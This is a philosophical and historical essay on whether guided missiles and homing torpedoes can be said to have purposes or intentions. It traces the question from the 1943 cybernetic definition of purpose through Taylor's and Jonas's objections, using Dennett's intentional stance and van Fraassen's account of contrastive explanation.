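# The intentional stance and the apparent purpose of guided missiles

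## The question and the terms it needs

A homing missile uses a sensor to track a target that a person has chosen, and corrects its own course towards it. If the target is a ship and the ship swings left, the missile swings left after it, and someone watching may well say, "It is trying to hit the ship." People talk about thermostats similarly, usually without meaning much by it. But engineers and philosophers have argued over how seriously to take such remarks since 1943, when early theorists of feedback (control that measures a gap and acts to reduce it) used it to define purpose. The best-known later proposal is the philosopher Daniel Dennett's intentional stance, which means predicting a thing's behaviour by treating it as a rational agent with beliefs and desires.

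The watcher's remark raises three separate questions: whether it helps anyone predict the missile, whether it explains the turn, and whether it is literally true.

A yes to one of these questions does not imply a yes to the others. A captain who thinks "it is trying to hit us" will expect the missile to follow the ship's next turn, and will mostly be right. But a good predictor need not be an explanation. A falling barometer is good ground for expecting a storm, but it is not why the storm comes. A useful assumption can also be false. Navigators can plot a course by treating the stars as points on a sphere that turns around the earth, though there is no such sphere. Bas van Fraassen (1980), in *Empiricism and Scientific Methodology*, makes a related point about scientific theories. If a theory answers the questions people care about, that is a reason to use it but no additional reason to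 believe it. Dennett ties prediction and truth more closely together. That is a substantial claim that needs an argument, so it should not be assumed at the start through loose wording.

### Four weapons

The more a person has already done, the less is left for a missile to be "trying" to do. Four cases cover the range.

| System | What a person decides | What the device settles |
|---|---|---|
| Unguided shell | The target, the aim and the moment of firing | Nothing; after firing, gravity and the air fix its path |
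| Steered missile | The target, the launch and each correction during flight | Only the movement that carries out each correction |
| Homing missile | The target and the launch | Each correction during flight |
| Target-selecting system | Whether to activate it, and within what limits (a place, a period, a kind of target) | Which particular target within those limits, and each correction after that |

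Official definitions draw roughly the same distinctions. The US Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, on autonomy in weapons, excludes unguided munitions and those that an operator guides manually. For the rest, DefenseScoop's *Pentagon updates guidance for development, fielding and employment of autonomous weapon systems* (2023) quotes two definitions. An autonomous weapon system, once activated, "can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator". A semi-autonomous one, such as a "fire and forget" homing munition, engages only the targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected. The Congressional Research Service likewise places such missiles among the weapons that go to targets a human has identified.

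The boundaries between these classes are less clear than the table suggests. An operator may select a group of ships and let the missile's equipment choose which one to strike. That weapon still counts as semi-autonomous, though on this one point it resembles a target-selecting system. A system that needs no further input to select and engage targets counts as autonomous even if a supervisor can override it. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* says that "autonomous weapons" has no settled meaning and that people routinely conflate the narrower classes. The table's four descriptions avoid the word "autonomous" and state only who or what determines the target and the course. They leave open whether anything in the list has aims of its own.

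### Purpose, function and goal

Ordinary usage does not settle that question either, because people use "purpose", "goal", "end" and "function" to describe humans, animals and machines alike (Woodfield 1976). These words need clearer definitions before anyone can ask which of them fits a missile, and in what sense.

A purpose is an end that someone acts to achieve or that a thing is there to serve. When a crew fires a shell to sink a ship, sinking the ship is the crew's purpose. It is also the shell's purpose, at least in the weak sense that the crew uses the shell for it. Much of the dispute is about whether a machine can have a purpose in any stronger sense.

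A function is the job that a part or device has within something larger. The function of the missile's sensor is to register the direction of the target. A failed sensor still has this function even though it no longer performs it, so a thing's function can differ from what it actually does.

Goal-directed behaviour tends towards an end state and adjusts when something disturbs it. In *Cognitive ethology*, the philosopher Jonathan Bennett gives a more exact definition. An animal has G as its goal if, reliably and for any action A within its physical powers, it does A whenever its situation and build mean that A would soon lead to G. An animal whose goal is eating, for example, will kill or climb when doing so would lead to eating. An unguided shell fails this test because it doesn't correct its course when a gust disturbs it. A homing missile seems to pass, at least over the range of turns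 it can make. The definition doesn't mention a mind, and whether it should is another part of the dispute.

### Intention and intentionality

An intention is a state of an agent that commits it to doing something or bringing something about. In *Intention* (1957), Anscombe introduces her subject through three uses of the word. A naval officer may intend to launch at dawn, may press a button with the intention of sinking a ship, and may press the button intentionally rather than lean on it by accident. Anscombe doubted that "intention" merely has several senses, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intention* (2009) describes the field's main task as finding what unites the three uses.

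Most people immediately feel the difference between a prediction, such as "The missile will hit the ship", and an expression of intention, such as an officer's "I am going to sink that ship". Anscombe refused to base an account of intention on that feeling, because the account has to explain the difference.

An intention differs from a strong desire because it involves commitment. The officer may badly want to fire and also want to wait, and a decision settles the matter in a way that the stronger of two wants does not. Donald Davidson, whose work shaped much of the later debate, at first tried to do without a separate state of intending. In his 1963 account, to give the intention with which someone acts is to redescribe the act in terms of a favourable attitude and a belief. He later saw a problem with this account, which is that people also intend to do things they have taken no step towards,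 such as reviewing a book they have yet to open. It is fairly easy to describe the missile's flight as if the missile had a desire to reach the ship and a belief that the ship is to the left, but much less clear what would count as its being committed to anything.

Most philosophers since Davidson have treated intention as a mental state, but some followers of Anscombe hold that to intend something is already to be carrying out an intentional action. The argument that a missile has no intentions because it has no mental states is therefore not quite neutral between the two views. The Anscombean view does not obviously support attributing intentions to the missile either, since the missile's flight would have to be an intentional action, and that is the point in dispute.

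Intentionality is the property of being about something, which is distinct from having an intention, despite the similar spelling. Speaks's *Intentionality* (2007) gives the example of a car's fuel gauge, whose needle position is about the amount of fuel in the tank. The term goes back to the Latin *tendere*, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intentionality* compares the mind to a bow whose arrows can point at different targets. The comparison is unfortunate for this topic because guided missiles have literal targets.

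Intentions have intentionality, because an intention to sink a ship is about the ship. Beliefs, hopes and fears have it too, and Speaks insists that intentions are no more central to intentionality than they are. The officer can believe that there is a ship to the north without intending to do anything to it, and the gauge has no intentions at all.

Someone who confuses "intentionality" with "intention" might argue that a signal inside the missile is about the position of the ship, so the missile has intentionality, so its flight is intentional, and so it intends to hit the ship. The argument goes wrong at "intentional", which is the adjective for both nouns. In Dennett's phrase "intentional system", the adjective refers to intentionality: he means anything whose behaviour people can explain and predict by ascribing beliefs and desires to it. The first step of the argument is also disputable,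 since some philosophers hold that a gauge or a signal is about something only because people use it that way.

### Four explanations of one turn

Suppose, then, that the ship turns left and the missile turns left. At least four explanations are available:

- The mechanism: the ship's movement changed the signal from the sensor, and the changed signal swung the missile round until the gap had closed.
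- The design: engineers built the missile so that it would turn towards whatever its sensor was following.
- The operator's purpose: an officer wanted that ship sunk and launched a missile that would follow it.
- The missile's own goal: the missile was after the ship, and turning left was the way to reach it.

Mechanism, design and the missile's own goal correspond roughly to Dennett's physical, design and intentional stances. The operator's purpose has no separate stance, because the rational agent in that case is the officer, not the missile.

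Two explanations compete only if they answer the same question. "Why did it turn left?" can be several questions, so more than one explanation on the list may be correct.

### Why this rather than that

On van Fraassen's view, the full form of a why-question is "why P in contrast to the other members of X?", where X is a set of alternatives that speakers usually leave unsaid. His example is "Why did Adam eat the apple?", whose meaning changes with the stress. It can mean why *Adam* ate the apple rather than someone else, why he ate *the apple* rather than some other fruit, or why he *ate* it rather than handing it back to Eve. "Because he was hungry" is a fair answer to the last question but doesn't answer the one about fruit.

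The answer to "Why did the missile turn left rather than go straight on?" must be something that differed between the two courses, and the obvious candidate is the ship's movement. The officer's wish to sink the ship does not explain the turn, because it would have been the same had the ship held its course and the missile flown straight. That wish does answer "Why did anyone launch the missile?", and the sensor's signal is irrelevant to that question. With a steered missile, the officer's purposes also help explain the turn, because the officer made the correction.

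A fact can also explain why an event happened rather than one alternative without explaining why it happened rather than another. Lipton's *Making a Difference* gives the example of a race at high altitude. The altitude may explain why Johnson won rather than Christie, if Johnson does particularly well in thin air and Christie does not. It will not explain why Johnson won rather than Williams if Williams is a high-altitude specialist too. Similarly, the fact that a weapon is a homing missile helps to explain why it turned rather than flying on like a shell, but not why it turned left rather than right, since homing missiles turn both ways.

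Even when the alternatives are fixed, the right answer depends on what kind of factor the questioner wants. A father asks his son why the porch light is on, and the son replies that the switch is closed and electricity is reaching the bulb. This reply is true but rude if the father wanted to hear that they were expecting company. If the two of them are rewiring the house and the father fears a short circuit, it is the right reply. In both cases the father is asking why the light is on rather than off, but he wants a different kind of factor. Van Fraassen concludes that an account explains something only relative to both a set of alternatives and a kind of relevance. In his example of a fatal crash, which he takes from Norwood Russell Hanson, the physician cites haemorrhage, the barrister the driver's negligence, the carriage-builder a defect in the brakes, and the civic planner tall shrubbery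 at the bend. One cannot simply add these answers together, because the planner holds the brakes fixed and imagines a clearer road, while the carriage-builder holds the road fixed and imagines better brakes.

Bengt Hansson, whom van Fraassen credits with first working out the point about contrasts, proposed a formula for when an answer favours one alternative over the rest. An answer A is a good answer to "why E in contrast to X?" exactly when Pr(E | A) is greater than the average of Pr(x | A) over the members x of X. Let X contain turning left, going straight and turning right, and suppose that, given that the ship turned left, the missile turns left with probability 0.96 and does each of the other things with probability 0.02. The average is one third, which is less than 0.96, so "because the ship turned left" passes. But "because the missile's smoke trail bends to the left" also passes,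 even though the bend is an effect of the turn. Van Fraassen's own counterexamples include the barometer and the storm, and a patient who takes vitamin C and gets over a cold, as nearly everyone does with or without it. The formula measures how well A predicts E, but an answer can predict E without explaining it.

People who ask why something happened do not usually spell out the alternatives they have in mind, so hearers must guess them. Besch and Gerstenberg (2026), in *Why Someone Asked ‘Why’*, tested how hearers do this, with 200 participants and 15 short vignettes. In one, Sally opens a window, and somebody asks why. Participants chose whether the questioner meant Sally rather than Frank, opening the window rather than leaving it shut, or the window rather than the air conditioning. Their choices followed most closely what other participants said could have happened instead (a correlation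 of 0.82), ahead of what they found most similar to the actual event (0.62) and what they had expected beforehand (0.58). These measures overlap heavily, and the vignettes concern people, not machines. Still, if the finding carries over, an engineer and a lawyer who hear "why did the missile turn left?" could easily assume different alternatives and seem to disagree when they are only answering different questions.

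Not everyone accepts that why-questions have this hidden structure. *The Contrast Theory of Why-Questions* (online 2022), a reply to van Fraassen and Alan Garfinkel, argues that we can and should read "why P?" and "why P rather than Q?" as equivalent. That would make the contrast less of a discovery about explanation, but people who disagree about the missile would still have to say which alternative they have in mind.

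The operator's purpose and the mechanism can both be correct explanations, because the first explains the launch and the second explains the turn. The mechanism and the missile's own goal are harder to reconcile, because both seem to answer the question "why left rather than straight on?". In *Folk-Psychological Explanations*, Bennett uses a thermostat to illustrate a real conflict of this kind. One can say that the thermostat does what it can to keep the room close to 68 degrees. But one can also say that its switch closes when its temperature falls to 66 and opens when it rises to 70, and explain this by a single kind of causal chain without mentioning 68 degrees as a goal. If the second description covers everything the thermostat does, it is hard to see what the first adds to the explanation.

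## 1943: purpose defined as steering by feedback

In *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology* (1943), the physiologist Arturo Rosenblueth, the mathematician Norbert Wiener and the engineer Julian Bigelow argued that science needs the concept of purpose, and that the concept fits a target-seeking torpedo as well as it fits a cat chasing a mouse. Their position opposes the view that talk of a thermostat's goal seems pointless if its switch accounts for everything it does. Their definition of purpose mentions neither a machine's mind nor the wishes of its builder. The paper grew out of work on shooting down aircraft.

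### The anti-aircraft predictor

An anti-aircraft shell could take 20 seconds to reach its target, so a gunner who aimed at the plane's present position would miss. Wiener (1948) describes this problem in *Cybernetics*. The simplest solution is to assume the plane will fly straight, but a pilot under fire zigzags. A pilot completely free to zigzag would be nearly impossible to predict. But turning too suddenly at high speed makes the pilot black out and may break up the plane, the controls take time to act, and a pilot under strain tends to fly as trained. Wiener thought these limits might make a curved course regular enough for a machine to forecast.

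Mindell (1996), in *Datum for its Own Annihilation*, dates the government contract for this work to December 1940. Wiener hired Bigelow, and they soon found that the apparatus that best followed a smooth curve went into violent oscillation when the curve had a corner. They turned to statistics instead, basing each forecast on how the plane's earlier positions had correlated with its later ones. When they demonstrated the predictor in July 1942, George Stibitz of Bell Labs said it gave him the feeling of having his mind read. Warren Weaver, who managed the research, wondered "whether this is a useful miracle or a useless miracle". It was useless for gunnery because the mathematics assumed a very long record of past flight, and a crew could track a plane for only a few seconds before needing the forecast.

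The work did give Wiener a way to study things he could not look inside. In the interview *The Ontology of the Enemy* (Najafi and Galison, 2003), the historian Peter Galison points out that nobody on the ground could question the pilot or inspect the plane. The plane might rock from side to side because of a design flaw, clumsy handling or a periodic gust of wind, but the cause made no difference to the prediction. Wiener then applied the same analysis to his own side's gunners, whose delays and errors the equipment also had to allow for.

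Wiener later claimed credit for bringing the theory of self-correcting machines into communication engineering, but Mindell's archival history shows that engineers at Bell Labs, MIT and elsewhere were already combining the two fields. The novelty of the 1943 paper lay more in using feedback to define purpose than in the engineering.

### Outputs, inputs and four questions

Rosenblueth and colleagues begin with a method. An output is any change that an object produces in its surroundings, and an input is any outside event that modifies the object. The "behavioristic" method examines the relation between the two and leaves out the object's internal structure. They contrast it with a "functional" method, which examines mainly that structure. (This is a special use of the word. It has nothing to do with function in the sense of a part's job.)

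"Behavior, Purpose and Teleology" defines behaviour as any change of a thing with respect to its surroundings. That covers almost everything, so the paper narrows it down with a series of yes-or-no questions. Each question below applies only to behaviour that got a yes to the one before it.

| Question | Yes | No |
|---|---|---|
| Does the object supply the energy for what it does? | Active | Passive: a thrown object, a soaring bird |
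| Can one interpret the behaviour as directed to a goal? | Purposeful: carrying a glass of water to the mouth | Purposeless, or random |
| Do signals from the goal alter the behaviour while it is under way? | Feedback, or "teleological": a machine that steers by the light of a moving lamp | Non-feedback: a snake striking at a frog |
| Does the object act on where the goal is going to be? | Predictive: a cat that runs to where the mouse will be | Non-predictive: an amoeba that simply follows a source |

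A goal here is a final condition in which the object reaches "a definite correlation in time or in space" with some other object or event. For a torpedo, that means being in the same place as the ship at the same time.

An unguided shell is ruled out by the first question because it is a thrown object. A homing missile under its own power reaches the fourth question. It resembles the amoeba if it always turns towards the ship's present position, and the cat if it heads for where the ship will be.

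Predictive behaviour divides further into orders. The cat makes a first-order prediction because it has to anticipate only the mouse's path. Someone throwing a stone at a moving target makes a second-order prediction because they have to anticipate the paths of both the target and the stone. Wiener's gunners likewise faced a second-order problem. Prediction also depends on what the senses supply. Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow argue that a bloodhound on a trail doesn't predict, because scent gives it information about place but not time. They suspect that other mammals can manage only low orders of prediction and that this may be part of what separates them from humans, but they offer no experiment to support the idea.

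"Behavior, Purpose and Teleology" is inconsistent on the third question. It divides purposeful behaviour into kinds with and without feedback, but also states that all purposeful behaviour may be considered to require negative feedback. Nahas (2025), in *Organisms as Agents*, suggests that the paper uses "feedback" in two ways. The snake needs a signal from the frog to start its strike, but the strike is too fast for any later signal to correct it. The paper calls behaviour teleological only if signals from the goal continue to correct it.

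The authors acknowledge that other classifications are possible and that each of their divisions arbitrarily picks out one interesting feature. They prefer this scheme partly because it applies to both machines and living things. Pickering, in *The Birth of Cybernetics*, writes that the paper erased the difference between machines, animals and humans, but that is true only for the study of behaviour. When comparing function, the authors found "deep differences", starting with the fact that organisms are made largely of proteins and machines largely of metal.

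### Why the torpedo passes

Rosenblueth and colleagues use three examples to reject the view, which some people had held, that every machine is purposeful because somebody made it for something. Designers of a roulette wheel try to keep it from tending towards any particular result. A clock has a purpose for its maker and runs in an orderly way, but its movement does not work towards a final condition. A gun can serve a definite purpose, but people can also fire it at random, and hitting something is not part of how the gun itself performs. By contrast, they call a torpedo with a target-seeking mechanism "intrinsically purposeful".

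If a ship changes course after the launch, the torpedo turns with it, unlike a gun's shell. The maker's intentions play no part in this test, and the clock fails it despite its careful design.

Nahas traces the idea to earlier American philosophers and psychologists, whom he calls purposive behaviourists. One of them, Edwin Holt, imagined in 1915 a creature with a single light-sensitive spot and a single fin on the opposite side. Light on the spot makes the fin beat, and the creature turns in a circle. A creature with a second spot and fin, placed the other way round, swims towards the light, because turning too far to one side exposes the other spot and triggers a correction. Holt compared the one-finned creature to a rocket that flies whichever way it happened to be pointing.

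Holt's colleague Ralph Barton Perry doubted that such adjustments were enough for purpose, because a response may restore a balance without happening *in order to* restore it. Perry looked instead to learning, where an animal tries one action after another until something works, and whatever makes it stop shows what it was after. A homing missile with a fixed steering rule never tries a different rule, so it would presumably fail Perry's test. Wiener had attended seminars by both men at Harvard, though Nahas concedes that the evidence of their influence is limited. The 1943 definition did not include Perry's requirement of learning.

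### Correction and overcorrection

Feedback is negative when it reduces a gap and positive when it enlarges one. *The Engineering of Purpose*, a chapter on the history of such devices, gives a household example of each. In a toilet tank, falling water lowers a float, which opens a valve, and the incoming water lifts the float until the valve closes. A microphone too near its loudspeaker picks up the speaker's sound and sends it through again, louder each time, until the speaker howls.

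Suppose a missile is pointing 20 degrees to the right of its target, and that at each step its steering removes a fraction k of the error. Then

new error = (1 − k) × old error.

With k = 0.5 the error runs 20, 10, 5, 2.5, and the missile settles onto the target. With k = 2.5 it runs 20, −30, 45, −67.5, where a minus sign means the missile is pointing to the left. Each correction goes in the right direction but is so large that it leaves the missile further off than before, and the missile misses.

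After n steps the error is 20 × (1 − k)ⁿ, which shrinks only if k is between 0 and 2. At k = 1 the missile removes the whole error in one step. At k = 1.5 it overshoots, but the error still shrinks, going from 20 to −10, 5 and −2.5. At k = 0 there is no feedback and the error stays at 20. A negative k is positive feedback, which steers the missile away from its target. At k = −0.5 the error grows from 20 to 30, 45 and 67.5. It reaches the same sizes at k = 2.5, where the missile steers back toward the target but overshoots by more each time.

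This rule leaves out a further problem, the delay in a real machine's corrections. Wiener gives the example of a ship's steering engine. If a correction is delayed and too abrupt, the rudder overshoots one way, then further the other way, until the mechanism breaks down.

Wiener and Bigelow wondered whether the same thing happened in people, and asked Rosenblueth if he knew of patients who overshoot when reaching for something like a pencil and then oscillate uncontrollably. Rosenblueth answered at once that the condition was well known, was called purpose tremor, and often occurred with injuries to the cerebellum, a part of the brain. The 1943 paper describes such a patient carrying a glass of water to his mouth. At rest he shows no obvious disorder, but as the glass gets nearer, his hand swings more and more widely, and the water spills. From this likeness, the paper tentatively suggests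 that the cerebellum's main job is to control the feedback in purposeful movement.

Wiener called the tremor "a most significant confirmation". Reasoning about steering had led two outsiders to ask about a real disorder, which certainly counts in the theory's favour. But this was one match, physicians already knew of the condition, and similar patterns of movement can have different causes. Wiener described the paper as a programme for future experiments. He also mentioned the opposite failure, in which patients who have lost the sense of where their limbs are, and do not compensate by watching, cannot pick up the pencil at all. In the numerical example, their k would be close to 0.

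"Behavior, Purpose and Teleology" treats the patient who spills the water as having a purpose that he does not fulfil. By the same reasoning, the missile with k = 2.5 has a goal that it fails to reach. An observer has to infer a goal in this sense from the direction of the corrections, because the behaviour may end in some other state.

### Interpretation or fact?

"Behavior, Purpose and Teleology" defines behaviour as purposeful if it "may be interpreted as directed to the attainment of a goal". This is a weak condition, since a determined observer can interpret almost anything in this way. The paper itself calls the definition "relatively vague, and hence operationally largely meaningless", but retains the concept of purpose as useful.

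"Intrinsically purposeful" is a much stronger phrase than "may be interpreted", and it is hard to see how purpose can be intrinsic to the torpedo if it depends on how somebody interprets the torpedo. "Behavior, Purpose and Teleology" also says that the purpose of a voluntary act is "not a matter of arbitrary interpretation but a physiological fact". Someone who decides to drink selects the drink and not a sequence of muscle contractions, while an experimenter who stimulates the motor regions of the brain gets movement without the purpose. This may well be right about people, but it relies on what they are aware of in themselves and on what goes on in the brain, and the behaviouristic method excludes both. It gives no direct support to the claim about the torpedo.

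The tension is smaller if interpretation enters only in the choice of final state. "Behavior, Purpose and Teleology" also gives a narrower definition, in which teleological behaviour is controlled by the difference between the object's present state and "the final state interpreted as the purpose". An observer proposes a final state, such as contact with the ship. Whether the distance from that state controls the torpedo's course is a question of fact, which anyone can test by moving the ship. The observer still has some choice, because "keeping the ship straight ahead" could also be the final state and both proposals will often fit, but that choice doesn't produce the torpedo's corrections.

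On this account, the torpedo's purpose is "intrinsic" only in the sense that the steering belongs to its own performance. The torpedo need not have a purpose for itself, as an animal looking for food seems to. Nahas complains that this use of the word is so far from its older meaning that the contrast with extrinsic purpose is no longer clear. The philosophers Richard Taylor and Hans Jonas soon raised related objections.

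"Behavior, Purpose and Teleology" also does not claim that a torpedo has intentions. It is about purposes and goals, and it does not argue that a machine that corrects its course is committed to anything. Galison says that for Wiener a sailor who cries "That torpedo is trying to get me" is making perfect sense, and that Wiener came to regard intention as nothing more than self-correcting motion, but this describes where Wiener's thinking led in the years after the paper.

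### Purpose without causes

The authors thought teleology had fallen into disrepute mainly because people took it to require a cause that comes after its effect. A hit that has not happened yet would have to make the missile turn. Their definition requires no such cause, and they see no conflict between teleology and determinism. But they go further and declare purposefulness "quite independent of causality, initial or final". This is a strange claim about a machine whose sensor makes it turn, and Nahas considers three ways of understanding it.

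Perhaps Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow meant to exclude only causation that runs in a straight line. In a feedback loop, the missile's heading affects the error and the error affects the heading. *The Engineering of Purpose* interprets their 1943 paper this way, as an account of present causes with present effects, acting in a circle. If this reading is right, purpose does explain the missile's turn, because citing the purpose means citing the loop. Nahas objects that they made their claim about purposefulness in general, which for them includes a snake's strike, and the strike has no such loop.

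They may instead have meant that purpose is only a description. The biologist Colin Pittendrigh later took this view of organisms, arguing that one can recognise that a thing is directed to an end without treating the end as a cause. Nahas finds this reading more convincing because they recommend a study of purpose that "avoids problems of causality", but he adds that much depends on what they meant by causality.

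He thinks the paper most likely assigns causes to the functional study of a thing's insides and purposes to the study of its behaviour. On this reading, anyone who asks how a future hit could cause a present turn has mixed the two up. His main evidence is the paper's last sentence, which contrasts causality, as a one-way "functional relationship", with teleology, which concerns behaviour. That evidence is suggestive but not decisive, because "functional relationship" may have its ordinary mathematical meaning there, that one quantity depends on another.

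Whichever reading is right, "Behavior, Purpose and Teleology" does not keep causes out of the study of behaviour. It defines an input as an event that *modifies* the object, and teleological behaviour as behaviour that the error *controls*, and both verbs are causal. So the missile still turned left because the ship moved and created an error for it to correct. An observer who knows the missile's goal knows which of the many things affecting it to watch, and what to expect when the ship makes a new turn. But naming the goal describes a pattern of causes without adding another cause.

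It also leaves some questions unanswered. The missiles with k = 0.5 and k = 2.5 have the same goal and start with the same error, but only one hits. An observer could work out k from outside by comparing each error with the correction that follows it, but would have to open up the second missile to learn why its k is 2.5.

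## 1950 to 1953: whose purpose does the torpedo carry out?

Under the 1943 definition, an observer can find a torpedo's goal by watching how it corrects its course. In 1950 Richard Taylor, a philosopher at Brown University, argued that the observer cannot do this without implicitly relying on human purposes. Three years later Hans Jonas argued that the goal belongs to the people who sent the torpedo. If Jonas is right, a sailor who cries "It's trying to hit us" is wrongly attributing the senders' goal to the torpedo.

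### Stopped clocks and loaded wheels

Taylor (1950), in *Comments on a Mechanistic Conception of Purposefulness*, took up the 1943 paper because cybernetics had since given it an importance few had foreseen. Some of his objections are that the paper's definitions are too broad. Under its definition of behaviour, a still object "behaves" whenever other things move around it. The paper also doesn't explain the "correlation" with another object or event that is supposed to make up a goal. Taylor took "correlation" to mean only that two things are mutually related, a condition that is very easy to meet.

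Nahas reports two cases that Taylor used to show this. The 1943 paper had given the roulette wheel and the clock as examples of machines with no intrinsic purpose. But a weighted wheel tends towards a particular result, and if the clock happens to break down at midnight on 1 January, its hands stop in a definite relation to the new year. By the 1943 definition, both machines have then become intrinsically purposeful.

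The clock is a good counterexample to the broad definition but not to the narrower one. Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow also described behaviour under negative feedback, in which the object's "margin of error" relative to a goal controls what it does. No such margin controlled the clock. If its owner had set it an hour slow, the same worn part would have stopped it at the same moment, with the hands at eleven. The 1943 paper is inconsistent about whether all purposeful behaviour needs feedback, and Taylor's clock is a good reason to insist that it does.

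The torpedo does correct its errors, but Taylor objected that nobody can identify the goal of an inanimate thing without tacitly bringing in human purposes. According to Nahas, he held that one should describe a torpedo as aimed at destroying the ship, not at the ship itself. But an observer can't infer that aim from the torpedo's corrections, because a practice torpedo with no explosive makes exactly the same turns as a live one. An observer who says the live one is meant to sink the ship is relying on knowledge of what navies want.

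A defender of the 1943 definition can instead propose the more modest goal of contact with the ship, since the torpedo's distance from contact does affect its steering. Other results are weaker candidates for the goal. The torpedo also ends its run with less fuel, but it would not take a longer route to use up extra fuel. So Taylor seems right that the corrections cannot show that destruction is the goal, but this doesn't mean the observer can always choose the goal.

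Taylor also restated negative feedback without mentioning a goal. In his version, the effects of what an object does act back on it indirectly and oppose whatever it is doing. This leaves out when the opposition occurs, so it doesn't show that "goal" was only a convenient word. A torpedo heading ten degrees to the right of the ship gets corrected, while one heading straight for it does not. Stating that difference requires mentioning the ship, but not anybody's wish to hit it.

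### A car that follows a man

Rosenblueth and Wiener (1950) replied to Taylor the same year in *Purposeful and Non-Purposeful Behavior*. They complained that he objected to nearly everything in their earlier paper and never explained what he meant by purpose. But they conceded that the loaded roulette wheel was purposeful, rather than tightening their definition to exclude it. Nahas notes that their revised scheme includes passive purposeful behaviour, with the loaded wheel and the compass as examples.

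If a compass needle has a purpose because it swings back to north after someone knocks it away, then a marble has one too, because it rolls back to the bottom of a bowl. Calling the torpedo purposeful would then no longer distinguish it from very simple objects.

Their best-known example, which *The Engineering of Purpose* reprints, is a car following a man along a road "with the clear purpose of running him down". They asked what important difference it would make to the analysis of the car's behaviour if mechanical sense organs and controls guided it instead of a human driver.

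When the man crosses the road, the car swerves after him, and when he doubles back, so does the car. A mechanism with the driver's steering rule would make the same swerves, so nobody could tell from them whether the driver or the mechanism was steering. Rosenblueth and Wiener thought this was how it should be, since they held that purpose must "be recognizable from the nature of the act", without studying or speculating about the acting object's structure.

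The man in the road has good reason to agree with them, because he should jump whoever or whatever is steering. The example is weaker as an argument about purpose. Readers learn the purpose at the outset, so they already know how to interpret the swerves when they imagine the car without a driver. The question is also narrow, because it covers only the analysis of behaviour. The difference would immediately be important to a detective, who could arrest a driver but would have to look for whoever sent a driverless car.

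Even the behaviour may differ if one watches for longer. If the man turns round and the driver recognises his own brother, the driver may brake, whereas a mechanism that only follows will carry on. An engineer could add a device that recognises faces, but the driver and the machine would then respond differently to some other event, such as a shouted apology. Rosenblueth and Wiener could reply that this is simply more behaviour, and that a machine that matched the driver in every such case would deserve the same description. That is a serious reply, but it also implies that the description suits the original car less well, because that car matches the driver only during the chase.

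### Taylor's account of purpose

In a rejoinder, Taylor accepted that he should have given his own conception of purpose, but denied that leaving it out weakened his criticisms. He was right, because a stopped clock can be a counterexample to a definition even if the person who mentions it has no better definition. He added that Ralph Barton Perry had discussed a nearly identical thesis in 1917, using the thermostat and the steam-engine governor as examples. In 1914, Stevenson Smith had described many cases of such behaviour as self-adjustment, without mentioning purpose, so anyone who calls them purposeful has to explain what the word adds.

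For Taylor, someone behaves purposefully when they want something and act in a way that they believe will get it. Neither the desire nor the belief has to be conscious. If a man's chair collapses under him, we can say he had believed it would hold him, even though he had not thought about the chair. Taylor also noted that people can know their own purposes without waiting to observe their own behaviour, whereas they have to observe other people's behaviour to learn theirs.

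On this account, the driver swerves because he wants to hit the man and believes that swerving will do it. The mechanism has a purpose only if it also has a desire and a belief. So two cars can follow identical courses and still differ in an important way, which answers the question Rosenblueth and Wiener asked.

However, it doesn't establish that the mechanism has no purpose. If beliefs can be tacit, there has to be some reason to deny that the mechanism tacitly believes the man is on the left. Its lack of conscious thought isn't enough, because the man in the chair wasn't thinking about the chair either. Presumably he counts as having the belief because he is the sort of creature that has beliefs. But then we need to explain what makes a creature that sort, and whether a machine could be one.

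Nahas sees the same problem in the earlier behaviourist debates. Holt and the cyberneticians wanted to define purpose without claiming anything about the nature of the thing that behaves, and their critics doubted that anyone could. Perry had already raised the case of a person hunting for a pin that isn't there, and one of Taylor's objections to the 1943 paper was that a goal may be missing.

### Jonas puts a pilot aboard

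Hans Jonas had studied under Martin Heidegger and left Germany before the Second World War. He worried about the destructive power of technology, and Nahas thinks he probably first encountered cybernetics in Canada, through the biologist Ludwig von Bertalanffy. His critique of 1953 tries to show that a target-seeking torpedo has no purpose at all, in these steps:

1. No part of the torpedo has the goal of hitting the ship. The sensor only responds to signals, and the rudder only moves.
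2. Put a human pilot aboard to do the steering. The craft now has someone in it with a purpose, but the purpose is the pilot's. He and the hull do not merge into one purposive thing.
3. Replace the pilot with a mechanism that moves the rudder as he did. The mechanism has no purpose.
4. Purpose does not spread from this mechanism to the whole torpedo, since the mechanism has none to spread.
5. To the commander who gave the order, the pilot was already a tool. The mechanism does the same job for the commander.
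6. So the torpedo serves a purpose, which is the commander's, but does not have one.

Jonas argues that cybernetics confuses serving a purpose with having one. A hammer serves the purpose of driving nails, but nobody thinks it wants to drive them. The confusion is easier to make with the torpedo because it steers itself, so it continues to serve the commander's purpose after he has stopped acting.

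In Nahas's reconstruction of the argument, the cyberneticians must choose whether the purpose of a piloted vessel belongs to the whole feedback loop or to the pilot. If it belongs to the loop, then pilot and vessel share it even while the pilot is aboard, but most people would say that it belongs to the pilot, even when he relies on instruments and powered controls. If the cyberneticians agree, they must also attribute the purpose to the mechanism that replaces him.

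Jonas rejected this second option too, because he did not think the pilot's purpose was a loop between his senses and his actions. The pilot keeps the craft steady as a means to some further end, which a complete description of the loop can leave out.

Jonas allowed that the pilot can be described as a robot if he is only following orders. But this moves the question to the commander, whose purpose the loop also leaves out. The commander may have orders of his own, and so may whoever gave them. Jonas thought this regress stops only at people's "ultimate concerns", the ends by which they live.

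The obedient pilot is also a problem for Jonas. A man who steers towards a ship under orders still intends to reach it, even if he would rather be at home, so he has a purpose while serving the commander's. A commander's ability to use something as a tool therefore does not show that it has no purpose. Jonas needs another reason to deny that the torpedo has one, and that reason has to come from the replacement of the pilot.

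### Does the purpose leave with the pilot?

Replacing the pilot with a mechanism removes his purpose from the craft. But it follows that no purpose remains only if the mechanism has none and a whole can't have a purpose when none of its parts does. Rosenblueth and Wiener would deny that the mechanism has no purpose, at least in their sense of the word.

Jonas has a fair argument against the idea that a torpedo as a whole could get a purpose from one of its parts. The pilot's real purpose did not spread to the hull he was sitting in, so it would be odd if a mechanism with no purpose gave one to the whole. But his opponents can say instead that the purpose, if there is one, comes from how the parts are arranged.

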